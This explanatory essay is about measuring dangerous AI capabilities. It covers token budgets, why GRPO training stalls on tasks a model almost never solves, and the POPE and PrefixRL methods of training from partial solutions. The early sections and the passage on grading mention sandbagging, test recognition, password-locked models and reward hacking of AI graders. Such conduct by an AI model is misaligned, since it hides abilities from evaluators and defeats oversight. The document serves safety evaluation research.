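# Reinforcement learning from partial human solutions as a way to measure dangerous capabilities

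## Why sampling a model can miss what it can do

Reinforcement learning from partial human solutions trains a language model on tasks that it almost never completes. The trainer gives the model the opening of a solution that a person wrote, lets the model continue, and rewards the continuations that end in a correct result. Researchers developed the method on hard mathematics problems. It also interests people who test AI models for dangerous abilities, because they may run a model on a task hundreds of times, see only failures, and still be wrong about what it can do. No published test of dangerous abilities appears to have used the method, and the case for using it there rests on results from mathematics and from models that researchers altered for experiments.

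A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a defended computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Developers and governments use the result to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Underestimating a model's ability is worse than overestimating it. An overestimate delays a product or adds unneeded safeguards, while an underestimate makes the ability available to everyone with access to the model, including some people with more time and money than the evaluator had.

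Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which is any procedure meant to bring a model's performance on a task up to what it is able to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, uses it in all its main risk areas. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to tools such as a command line, and choosing the best of several responses. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, signatories must use elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

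The code's wording points to two different reasons why a capability may stay hidden. Success may simply be rare. A long task has many places where an attempt can go wrong, and perhaps one attempt in thousands gets past all of them. Alternatively, the model may withhold the ability, by refusing or by sandbagging, which means underperforming deliberately on a test or task. An evaluator who looks only at scores sees the same column of failures in both cases, but the remedies differ. Enough attempts will sooner or later expose a rare success. They may never expose a withheld one, since a model that reliably recognises a test can fail the thousandth attempt as it failed the first. (To study withholding under controlled conditions, researchers build password-locked models, which show an ability only when a password is in the prompt.)

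Some failures have a mundane cause, such as a fault in tool use. AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* found such faults alongside refusals in its review of 6,390 test transcripts. An attempt that ends in a tool fault is poor evidence of whether the model can do the task, so evaluators need to find these attempts before trying more elaborate methods.

### What repeated attempts can show

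A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the model. The usual summary of many rollouts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts succeeds. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model succeeds on average once in 10,000 rollouts (a hypothetical rate), an evaluator who runs 100 rollouts has a 1% chance of seeing a success. With 1,000 rollouts the chance is 9.5%, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000. An evaluator who sees 100 failures in 100 rollouts can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3%. A much lower rate may be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once and can tell when an attempt has worked.

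Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, described the same gap for models in public use. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. For each query, they measured the probability of a harmful output, even where no sampled answer contained one, and projected how the largest of these probabilities would grow with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. For most of these experiments, they computed the probability of a specified harmful text, or of a keyword in it, directly from the model, which takes little compute. A network intrusion that takes hours has no single text of that kind, so an evaluator of long tasks still has to run attempts.

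### Larger budgets before training

Each attempt also has a budget, usually a cap on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the cap is too low, even a capable model fails. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The number rose with the time a skilled person needs, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task, so a fixed cap rules out the longest tasks first. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed "The Last Ones", a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. About 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. When the cap was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the best models complete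 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the institute's technical paper, reports more uneven results. The researchers tested 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), though not every model on every benchmark. They let the models submit answers repeatedly, and automatically summarised earlier work when it grew too long for the model to read at once. For the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they compared the score at the budget that published tests normally use with the score at their own budget cap.

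| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Mean gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
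| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because they are measured from a high starting budget, as published tests of software skill already allow millions of tokens. AISI puts the gain on the same two benchmarks at about 25% when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. Every model levelled off within the usual budget on HealthBench, but all ten models on the shorter cyber tasks were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, so their scores on those tasks are lower bounds.

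How an evaluator divides the tokens also matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long rollout with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Using ten rollouts raised the share of questions solved from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse with the ten short rollouts. The FrontierMath set had just twelve problems, so it gives weak support for fine comparisons. Still, drawing many short samples can miss an ability that one long run would show.

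A model that runs out of tokens on a task might have failed even with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of security challenges, yet doubling its budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens changed almost nothing. But doubling is a small increase. In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that success on AISI's tasks rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles. In their illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

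An evaluator should therefore normally try a larger budget before training. It leaves the model unchanged, which avoids the dispute over whether training reveals an ability or teaches it. A single run is also affordable. AISI paid around $10 on average for a run of 50 million tokens, and always less than $60. But the cost rises steeply when success is rare. At $10 a run and the hypothetical success rate of 1 in 10,000, the first success on one task would cost $100,000 on average. Extra tokens also do little for a model that starts with the wrong approach on nearly every attempt, or for one that withholds its ability.

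### Why training stalls when every attempt fails

Training changes the success rate itself. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies example answers and the model learns to reproduce them. In outcome-reward reinforcement learning, the model produces its own rollouts, a grader checks the final result of each, and training makes the rollouts with correct results more likely and the others less likely. This second method suits an evaluator who can check whether a task succeeded but doesn't have many worked examples. It can turn occasional successes into regular ones, but only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

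That condition is strict in one of the most common algorithms, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO draws a group of rollouts on the same problem and gives each a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each. The difference is the rollout's advantage, and it sets how strongly, and in which direction, training changes the probability of that rollout:

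advantage = reward − average reward of the group.

In a group of 16 rollouts with one success, the average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625. The successful rollout has an advantage of +0.9375, and each failure has an advantage of −0.0625. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.) If all 16 rollouts fail, the average is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. It also learns nothing if all 16 succeed, because every reward again equals the average.

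If a model succeeds once in 10,000 rollouts, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9999^16, or 0.16%. Only about one group in 625 teaches the model anything, but the trainer still has to run the others. If the opening of a human solution raises the success rate to 10%, the probability becomes 1 − 0.9^16, or 81.5%. Both success rates are invented, and a real opening might help much less, but the example shows how sharply the learning signal depends on the starting success rate.

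The loss of signal is easy to overlook. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper, points out that loss curves and accuracy figures look stable even when the updates no longer have any effect. An evaluator testing for a dangerous capability could train a model on a task for days, see no improvement and report that even reinforcement learning had failed to bring the ability out, when the model had received no usable training.

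Groups can fail to give a training signal even when success is not extremely rare. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four rollouts while training a model on school-level mathematics. In 69% of the groups, all four rollouts had the same result, mostly failure, so they gave no signal. The researchers attributed the problem to the group average rather than to reinforcement learning itself. When they replaced the advantage with a fixed +1 for success and −1 for failure, accuracy after training was 73.8%, compared with 28.4% using the group average. With groups of eight, the gap narrowed to 85.8% for the fixed values and 81.7% for the group average.

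It seems doubtful that a better formula could replace the human opening when successes are very rare. With fixed rewards, a group of failures does produce an update, but it pushes the model away from what it just tried, not toward anything that works. A theorem by Nie and colleagues supports this. It shows that the expected useful push from all-failure groups is proportional to the gradient of the success rate, p, with respect to the model's parameters. That gradient equals p multiplied by the average direction that would make correct rollouts more likely, so the push generally fades as p approaches zero. Their model also answered 25.5% of the test questions correctly before any training, a much higher success rate than 1 in 10,000.

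The remaining option is to change where the rollout begins. The evaluator gives the model the problem and the opening part, or prefix, of a human-written solution. The model writes the continuation, the grader checks the final result, and outcome-reward reinforcement learning proceeds as usual, now with enough successes to learn from. Afterwards the evaluator tests the model on the problem without the prefix. The evaluator relies on this last score because a person had already done part of the work in the guided version. The method depends on back-generalization, which means that training on guided problems improves performance on unguided ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) set out to produce this effect in mathematics.

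## Reinforcement learning from partial human solutions

Qu and colleagues call their method Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE). Privileged information, such as the opening of a worked solution, is available to the model during training but not in the final test. "On-policy" means that the model learns only from text it generated itself. The researchers developed POPE on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with 4 billion parameters, using mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

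They took the problems from DAPO-MATH-17K, AceReason and levels 5 to 8 of Omni-MATH, and kept a problem only if the model failed it in all 128 rollouts. Each rollout could run to 32,000 tokens, so that problems would not count as hard merely because the model ran out of tokens.

Qu and colleagues nevertheless report that the untrained model succeeds in 0.57% of rollouts on the final set of hard problems and has a pass@16 of 7.4%. A problem with a 0.57% success rate has a 48% chance of producing 128 failures in a row, so the model could already solve at least some of these problems, though rarely. The results are therefore better evidence about rare successes than about abilities that a model lacks altogether or withholds.

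### Remedies that did not work

Before using human solutions, the researchers tried to make ordinary reinforcement learning work on the hard problems. Plain GRPO eventually earned reward on only about 6% of them.

A standard remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more possible next tokens, in the hope that more varied attempts will include a correct one. Qu and colleagues combined the bonus with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The share of solvable problems stayed close to plain GRPO's. Entropy rose sharply early in training, and the model never recovered.

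They also loosened clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. A tight limit holds back learning from a rare success, but loosening it made no more problems solvable, and entropy rose again. According to the researchers, a single update cannot make the rare solution likely, but it does take probability away from the tokens the model used to favour, so the next attempts are more random and no more successful.

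Another idea is to train directly for pass@k instead of for the success of single rollouts. If c of the n rollouts in a group are correct, the formula that Qu and colleagues used gives each rollout a weight of

k/n if it is correct,

(k/n) × [1 − C(n−1−c, k−1) / C(n−1, k−1)] if it is incorrect,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take a group of eight with one success, and k = 4. The success has a weight of 0.5, and each failure has a weight of 0.21, because a failure in the same group as a success does no harm to pass@4. This keeps the model's attempts varied on problems that it can already solve, but it narrows the gap between success and failure, which is the last thing a trainer wants when successes are scarce. If all eight rollouts fail, every weight is 0, so the method stalls just as GRPO does. In the experiments, raising k consistently lowered both the average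 reward and the share of solvable problems.

The researchers also tried mixing in easier problems, since skills learned on them might carry over to the hard ones. They combined 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. The score on the hard problems rose faster at first, then levelled off below the score from training on hard problems alone. Mixing in problems that the model solved about 60% of the time gave an even worse result.

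### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues attribute this harm to ray interference. Schaul and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for the tendency of on-policy reinforcement learning to keep improving on tasks that already produce reward, which hinders learning on tasks that have not yet produced any. Because the gradient shrinks with the success rate, a problem that the model solves in 30% of rollouts contributes 3,000 times as much to an update as one that it solves in 0.01%, other things being equal. Because all problems share one set of model weights, an update that helps the easy problem can also make the right approach to the hard one less likely.

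To isolate the effect, the researchers trained the model on two problems, one easy and one hard. When they trained it on the hard problem alone, reward often stayed at zero until a chance success, after which the model learned the problem quickly. When they added an unrelated easy problem, the model mastered the easy one but took much longer to learn the hard one. A closely related easy problem was less harmful, although the paper is inconsistent on whether it helped slightly or still slowed learning. The two easy problems were equally difficult for the untrained model, so difficulty can't explain the difference. Adding a guided version of the hard problem clearly sped up learning and reduced the number of rollouts needed.

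An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, submitted anonymously to a 2026 conference, shows the same pattern over a full training run. The share of problems the model failed in all 16 rollouts fell at first and then rose. After about 150 training steps, the model could no longer solve some problems it had solved before training. Meanwhile, the share it solved every time kept growing, so average reward would not have revealed this decline.

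If the same thing happens outside mathematics, training one model on a whole suite of dangerous tasks could lower its score on the hardest ones, which are often the most important for a risk threshold.

### The algorithm

POPE needs a full solution to every hard problem. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Cut the solution at a few evenly spaced points. Let the untrained model continue from each point, and keep the shortest prefix from which it reaches the right answer at least once. If no prefix works, choose a random one that is shorter than a quarter of the solution.
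2. Build the guided problem, which consists of the original problem, the prefix and an instruction. The instruction tells the model to study the partial solution, identify the steps already there and complete the solution from where it stops.
3. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided problems. The model makes up to eight rollouts on each, with at most 16,384 tokens per rollout.
4. Test the model on the unguided problems.

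A guided rollout y is a sample from π(y | x, z, I), where π is the model, x the problem, z the prefix and I the instruction. An unguided rollout is a sample from π(y | x). The unguided half of the mixture contributes little at first because nearly every group fails. Once training on the guided half begins to improve unguided performance, some unguided rollouts succeed, and training then directly reinforces solving the problem from the start.

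The prefix should be short because a model given most of the solution may need only to copy the last line, which would leave it too little to learn. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success rate on difficult problems from MATH, a widely used benchmark, rose from 9.1% with no prefix to 79.0% with the whole solution in the prompt.

The human text is part of the prompt, and the model is trained only on what it writes after that text. Qu and colleagues chose this approach because training on the solutions themselves went badly. When they fine-tuned the model to match the solutions closely, it memorised them and then produced too little variety for reinforcement learning to improve on. When they stopped sooner, the model could not reliably write in its own style or in that of the solutions. Written solutions are also much shorter than the model's own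 reasoning, and usually leave out the false starts and checks that the model uses to reach an answer.

Although the method is meant to use human solutions, some of the prefixes for the DAPO problems came from solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger AI model.

### One problem worked through

Qu and colleagues print one of their hard problems together with its prefix. For whole numbers n and k with n ≥ 4k, the task is to find the smallest λ such that all positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ satisfy

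Σ aᵢ / √(aᵢ² + aᵢ₊₁² + … + aᵢ₊ₖ²) ≤ λ.

The sum has n terms, and the numbers are arranged in a circle, so a₁ follows aₙ. Each term compares one number with itself and the k numbers after it.

A natural first try is to make all the numbers equal, so that every term is 1/√(k+1). With n = 4 and k = 1, the sum is 4/√2, or about 2.83. Other choices do better, but a model that starts with equal numbers may never find them.

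The prefix names the sum, gives λ as its largest possible value, and suggests the sequence aᵢ = xⁱ⁻¹ for some small x. It ends there, so the model still has to work out how the sum behaves for this sequence. With x = 0.1, the four numbers are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Each of the first three is ten times as large as the number after it, so its term is about 0.995. Because the numbers are arranged in a circle, the last one is followed by 1, and its term is about 0.001. The sum is about 2.99, and it approaches 3 as x shrinks.

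For general n and k, the first n − k terms approach 1 and the last k approach 0, so λ must be at least n − k. No other choice of numbers forces a larger λ when n ≥ 4k, but this needs a separate proof. The grader compares only the final expression, so a rollout that ends in n − k earns full reward even without that proof.

After training, the model attempted the problem without the prefix. It rewrote each term using the ratios between neighbouring numbers, then wrote that a term approaches 1 when the following numbers are much smaller, and that this can't happen everywhere at once because the numbers form a circle. It did not produce the sequence from the prefix. Qu and colleagues print only parts of this attempt, without a final answer, so the excerpts show a change of approach but don't show that the model solved the problem.

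### Results

The table gives Qu and colleagues' results in per cent, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@16 after it. All tests used no prefixes and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per rollout. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for school students, and HMMT is usually harder.

| Training | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
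| Hard problems | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
| Hard and guided | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| Hard, 256 easy | 8.2 / 23.8 | 57.2 / 82.5 | 37.2 / 62.8 |
| Hard and guided, 256 easy | 14.3 / 38.9 | 58.8 / 83.9 | 38.1 / 67.2 |
| Hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
| Hard and guided, 1,000 easy | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0 / 12.4 | 33.9 / 64.1 | 24.5 / 48.1 |
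| Fine-tuning on prefixes and the model's own correct continuations | 5.1 / 24.5 | 38.1 / 77.6 | 30.1 / 50.9 |

Plain reinforcement learning raised pass@16 on the hard problems from 7.4% to 32.9%. With guidance it reached 42.5%, which is the basis for the claim that POPE solves about 10% more of them. Plain reinforcement learning can learn slowly on these problems because, at the untrained model's success rate of 0.57%, about one in 22 groups of eight rollouts contains a success. The 6% from the early experiments is much lower partly because they used a stricter measure, with eight attempts of 16,000 tokens. Guidance added only two points at pass@1, so it mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve given repeated attempts. Its advantage might be larger on problems with a much lower starting success rate.

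The benefit was larger when the training set also contained easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems included, pass@1 on the hard problems was 2.2% without guidance and 14.0% with it. This is the strongest result for POPE in the table, and it fits the ray interference explanation.

Qu and colleagues lead with results on AIME 2025, where the model trained with guidance and 256 easy problems reached 58% pass@1 and 83% pass@16, compared with 48% and 77% for the untrained model. The model trained on the same mixture without guidance reached 57.2% and 82.5%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the 1.6 points that guidance added at pass@1 amount to about half a problem. The table has no margins of error. Guidance made more difference on HMMT 2025, where it raised pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4% with 1,000 easy problems.

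An evaluator would care most about the hard problems, because evaluators usually want to find out whether a model can do one particular task. But the researchers tested the model on the same hard problems they had trained it on, so it could have learned to associate a problem with its short final answer without being able to derive that answer.

*Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* includes a partial safeguard by testing the model on hard problems it had not seen in training. With prefixes from Gemini, POPE had the best overall pass@k on those problems. On the training problems, fine-tuning on prefixes and successful continuations before reinforcement learning did better than POPE at pass@8. In the later paper, Qu and colleagues found that the model could solve fewer problems after a similar fine-tuned start than after POPE. The two versions used different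 problems and tests for hardness, so it is still unclear whether POPE works better than starting with fine-tuning.

The earlier version used the shortest prefix from which the untrained model succeeded in at least 30% of 16 rollouts, and also compared this choice with other prefix lengths. Prefixes of random length did about as well on the training problems and AIME but worse on the unseen problems and HMMT. Giving the first quarter of every solution worked worst, reducing the number of unsolved problems no faster than plain reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that long prefixes make some problems so easy that they dominate training, as ordinary easy problems do.

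### Why the gains may outlast the prefix

Qu and colleagues explain the transfer by splitting a solution into two parts. The model must first reach a promising intermediate state, such as the idea of using a shrinking sequence, and must then finish from there. Its success rate is roughly

p = P(reach a promising state) × P(finish from it).

Suppose that each probability is 1%. The model then succeeds once in 10,000 rollouts. If training on guided problems raises the chance of finishing to 50%, the success rate on the unguided problem rises to 1 in 200, even if the model is no better at getting started. Successes are then frequent enough for training on the unguided problem to improve the start as well. (The numbers are invented, but the structure is that of the researchers' argument.)

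The method's weak point is that learning to continue a human solution the model would never have written may not help it from any state it reaches by itself. The researchers think the skill transfers for two reasons. The model follows instructions well, so it can build on an unfamiliar prefix. It also often backtracks, restating and rechecking earlier steps, so its guided rollouts pass through states close to the beginning of the problem, which an unguided rollout may plausibly reach too.

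They tested this by instructing the model to use the partial solution silently, without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. If backtracking matters, this should weaken the transfer. The model solved more of the guided problems than under the original instruction, but its pass@32 on the unguided problems was lower. On the inequality problem, the model trained this way set all the numbers equal, tried standard inequalities and got no further.

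The experiment is good evidence that restating the prefix helps. It is weaker evidence for the account of overlapping states, because a simpler explanation also fits the result. When the model paraphrases the prefix, the paraphrase becomes part of its rollout, and a correct final answer makes that paraphrase more likely. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* describes the mechanism in much the same way, with the model learning to restate the problem and then produce the prefix's missing content on its own. The solution's exact words are not a training target, but the model can still learn some of the solution's ideas by paraphrasing them. It matters a great deal to an evaluator whether the model contributed those ideas or picked them up from the solution.

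### Results from other researchers

*When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model trained on prefixes may come to depend on them and perform poorly when they are removed. Two other groups have tried POPE or a similar method, with mixed results.

Agrawal and colleagues, at Meta and Columbia University, reimplemented the method on three sizes of Qwen2.5, an older model. They trained on 595 MATH problems that the 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 64 rollouts. The table compares plain GRPO with their version of POPE. The scores are again percentages from tests without prefixes.

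| Model size (parameters) | Training problems, pass@16: GRPO | POPE | Three benchmarks, mean pass@1: GRPO | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7.0 | 13.2 | 27.8 | 30.3 |
| 3 billion | 6.2 | 14.3 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 7.4 | 10.9 | 17.6 | 17.9 |

They conclude that small models have trouble carrying guided learning over to unguided problems. On the benchmarks, POPE's advantage almost disappeared below 7 billion parameters, and on AIME problems the two smaller models did worse with it than with plain GRPO. But on the training problems, which are the comparison closest to an evaluator's purpose, guidance helped at every size and raised pass@16 by a factor of nearly two or more at 3 and 7 billion parameters. The figures for the two smaller models come from single runs.

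Agrawal and colleagues also object that guided training optimises the expected reward given the problem and the prefix, whereas the final test measures the expected reward given the problem alone. They construct a small example in which the best policy for one is useless for the other. The objection applies less strongly to POPE, because half of its training problems have no prefix, but those problems help only after the model has begun to solve some of them.

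Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a clearer failure in *PIVOT*. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on Survo, a logic puzzle about filling a grid with numbers to match given totals. The model improved little when given prefixes from a stronger model. To rule out errors in the prefixes as the cause, the researchers took new ones from correct solutions, but the model still made little progress. It improved when they also trained it to reproduce the prefix, which POPE does not do. Yang and colleagues conclude that teaching a model to continue from a set of decisions does not necessarily teach it to make those decisions.

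Model size may explain part of this result, given the pattern Agrawal and colleagues found. The task may also matter. A model can often recover the idea behind the opening of a proof by rethinking the problem, but the first numbers in a puzzle grid may contain much less information about why they are right. A network intrusion could resemble either case, depending on whether its opening is an idea the model can reconstruct or a series of particular choices. An evaluator who sees no improvement after guided training therefore cannot conclude that the model lacks the ability.

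### Restarts from human demonstrations

Starting partway through a human success is an older idea than language models of this kind. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, applied it to an Atari game in which random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They recorded one playthrough and began training the agent close to its end. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstrator's score on the rest of the game, they moved the starting point a little earlier, until the agent was playing from the beginning. As in POPE, the updates excluded the demonstrator's actions.

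If reaching a reward takes N correct choices in a row, each between two actions, random exploration needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps, or about a million for N = 20. Working backwards needs on the order of N² steps, or about 400. Salimans and Chen confirmed this difference in a simple test environment. On the full game, the agent outperformed the demonstration, scoring 74,500 compared with 71,500. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrators and used a reappearing key that they had not known about.

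The method worked much less well on the games Gravitar and Pitfall, where the researchers could not find settings that let training work back to the start of the game. Even on Montezuma's Revenge, the average score dropped to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

Salimans and Chen found the moving starting point essential, and it also means that training ends under the same conditions as the test. POPE keeps each prefix fixed and relies on transfer to the problem without the prefix, which Qu and colleagues justify by noting that modern reasoning models backtrack. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) returns to a moving start for language models, adjusting the prefix length during training and reducing it to zero by the end. A shrinking prefix lets an evaluator see how much help the model still needs at each stage.

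### The need for a reliable check

All of these experiments could tell success from failure easily and reliably. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one, which takes very little compute. Qu and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with a batch size of 32, which means at least 32,000 graded rollouts, too many for human graders to keep up with.

Some dangerous tasks allow a similar check. In a simulated cyberattack, a program can test whether the model obtained a secret file. It is much harder to tell whether written instructions would enable a novice to make a pathogen. An expert needs time to judge each set of instructions, and testing them in a laboratory would be slow and dangerous. An evaluator could use another AI model as the grader, but training would then reinforce anything the grader scores highly, including convincing mistakes. This is a form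 of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task.

A program that correctly checks the final answer can still miss flaws in the reasoning. One human solution that Qu and colleagues print asserts without proof that no smaller answer is possible, and a program that reads only the final line would accept it. A faulty argument seldom reaches the right formula by luck in their problems, but on a task with only two possible answers, a guess would be right half the time and training would reinforce it.

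Obtaining and securing the solutions is a further expense. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, points out that POPE works only on problems with known solutions and is expensive when those solutions are expensive to obtain. Mathematicians have published solutions to thousands of competition problems, but for a dangerous task, the evaluator would need someone who can already do it, and would then have to keep the written solution as secure as the trained model.

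## What carries over when the prefix is removed

PrefixRL does not need a person who can already do the task, because it takes its prefixes from the model's own rare successes. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Reuse your FLOPs*) sampled a model on each hard problem until it produced one correct solution, then used openings of that solution as prefixes. Setlur also co-wrote POPE, so the two methods do not come from independent groups.

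Finding a rare success takes many attempts, but the researchers point out that developers have often made them already, since earlier training runs and tests leave many saved rollouts, a few of them correct.

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the researchers first fine-tuned on long worked reasoning. They chose 1,000 problems from DAPO and levels 6 to 8 of Omni-MATH on which the fine-tuned model had a pass@512 of zero. It solved every one of these problems when the researchers sampled it for longer, so its true success rate on them was above zero, as with POPE's hard problems.

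### The objective and the choice of prefix

PrefixRL trains the model π to maximise the sum of two terms:

Σ E[r(x′, y)] over guided problems x′ + Σ E[r(x, y)] over unguided problems x.

Here y is a rollout by π on the given problem, r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and E is the average over rollouts. A guided problem x′ is the original problem plus the first h tokens of the stored solution. Setlur and colleagues cut each stored solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, giving 3,000 guided problems to mix with the 1,000 unguided ones.

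As in POPE, the researchers mask the gradient on the prefix, so the model learns only from its own continuation. When they instead fine-tuned the model on the stored solutions before reinforcement learning, its rollouts became too similar to one another, and pass@64 fell after about 100 training steps. When they included the solutions in the reinforcement learning itself, with a statistical correction for their origin, the gradient suddenly grew and the reward collapsed.

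These prefixes give away much more of the solution than POPE's, which are as short as possible. The researchers wanted each prefix to reach a step that reveals the strategy. For five problems, they measured the untrained model's accuracy from prefixes of different lengths. Accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a decisive step, such as using a particular lemma, and then jumped.

Half of a solution may provide almost no help if the decisive step comes later. Before training, an evaluator can look for that step by running the model from several cut points and seeing where its success rate jumps. The position of the jump also indicates which part of the task is hard for the model. In a simulated network intrusion, the decisive step might be noticing that one server runs a vulnerable program, though these experiments did not test a task of that kind.

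### Compute and accuracy

The strongest baseline was supervised fine-tuning on the stored solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. On the unguided training problems, PrefixRL scored over three times as high as this baseline, a lead of more than 45 percentage points. When Setlur and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the lead was 30 points.

PrefixRL also needed about half as much compute as this baseline to reach the same training accuracy, even counting the rollouts spent on finding the first successes. The researchers estimated compute as 2ND operations for generating D tokens with a model of N parameters, and 6ND for training on D tokens. Much of the reduction comes from shorter rollouts. Three-quarters of the training problems started from a partial solution, so the model had less to write and generated fewer than half as many tokens per batch as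 in ordinary reinforcement learning. A similar reduction would matter to an evaluator whose tasks take hours.

The researchers measured these gains on the training problems, so the model may have memorised answers, as with POPE. The results on new problems are more reassuring. At equal compute, PrefixRL improved pass@1 on AIME 2025 by 12% over the fine-tuned baseline. If that means percentage points, the gain is three or four of the 30 problems. The researchers also report that pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025, apparently from a weaker starting point, and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025.

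PrefixRL's lead on AIME 2025 widened with more attempts, to 18 points at pass@8 and 28 at pass@64. On the training problems, pass@32 kept rising under PrefixRL while the baselines mostly levelled off. PrefixRL therefore enabled the model to solve new problems, at least within 32 attempts, and made it more consistent on problems it could already solve.

### What the theorems guarantee

Training on altered problems could in principle pull a model away from what helps on the original ones. Setlur and colleagues prove that this conflict disappears at the optimum, provided that every stored solution is correct and that some policy μ in the model class can produce them all. In symbols, μ(y | x) = 1 for each problem x and its stored solution y. (The model class is the set of all policies that the network could represent with different weights.)

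Write J(π) for the unguided term, J_pre(π) for the two-term objective and C for the number of guided problems. Each guided problem earns at most 1, so

J_pre(π) ≤ C + J(π).

The policy μ solves every problem with or without a prefix, so it reaches the highest possible total. Any other policy that reaches this total must also solve every unguided problem, and therefore maximises J(π) too.

This guarantee applies only to a perfect score. With 3,000 guided and 1,000 unguided problems, a model that solved every guided problem and no unguided ones would earn 75% of the maximum score. The theorem does not rule out training that gets stuck there.

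A further theorem limits how far the trained policy falls short on unguided problems after T updates with N rollouts each. With probability at least 1 − δ,

max J − J(trained) ≤ O(√(KL(μ‖π₀) / T) + √(log(T|F| / δ) / N)).

KL(μ‖π₀) measures how far μ is from the untrained model π₀, and is large when π₀ would be very unlikely to write the stored solutions. |F| is the number of functions the algorithm can choose from when it predicts the reward from a partial solution. The O omits a constant factor. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the first term, and quadrupling the rollouts per update roughly halves the second.

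The researchers add that if the model needed at most R attempts to find each stored solution, the KL term is only on the order of log R, or about 9 for R = 10,000. This step is doubtful because the figure applies to the model's whole range of correct solutions, whereas the theorem assumes a policy that always writes one particular solution. Even the model that wrote a text of several thousand tokens is extremely unlikely to write exactly the same text again.

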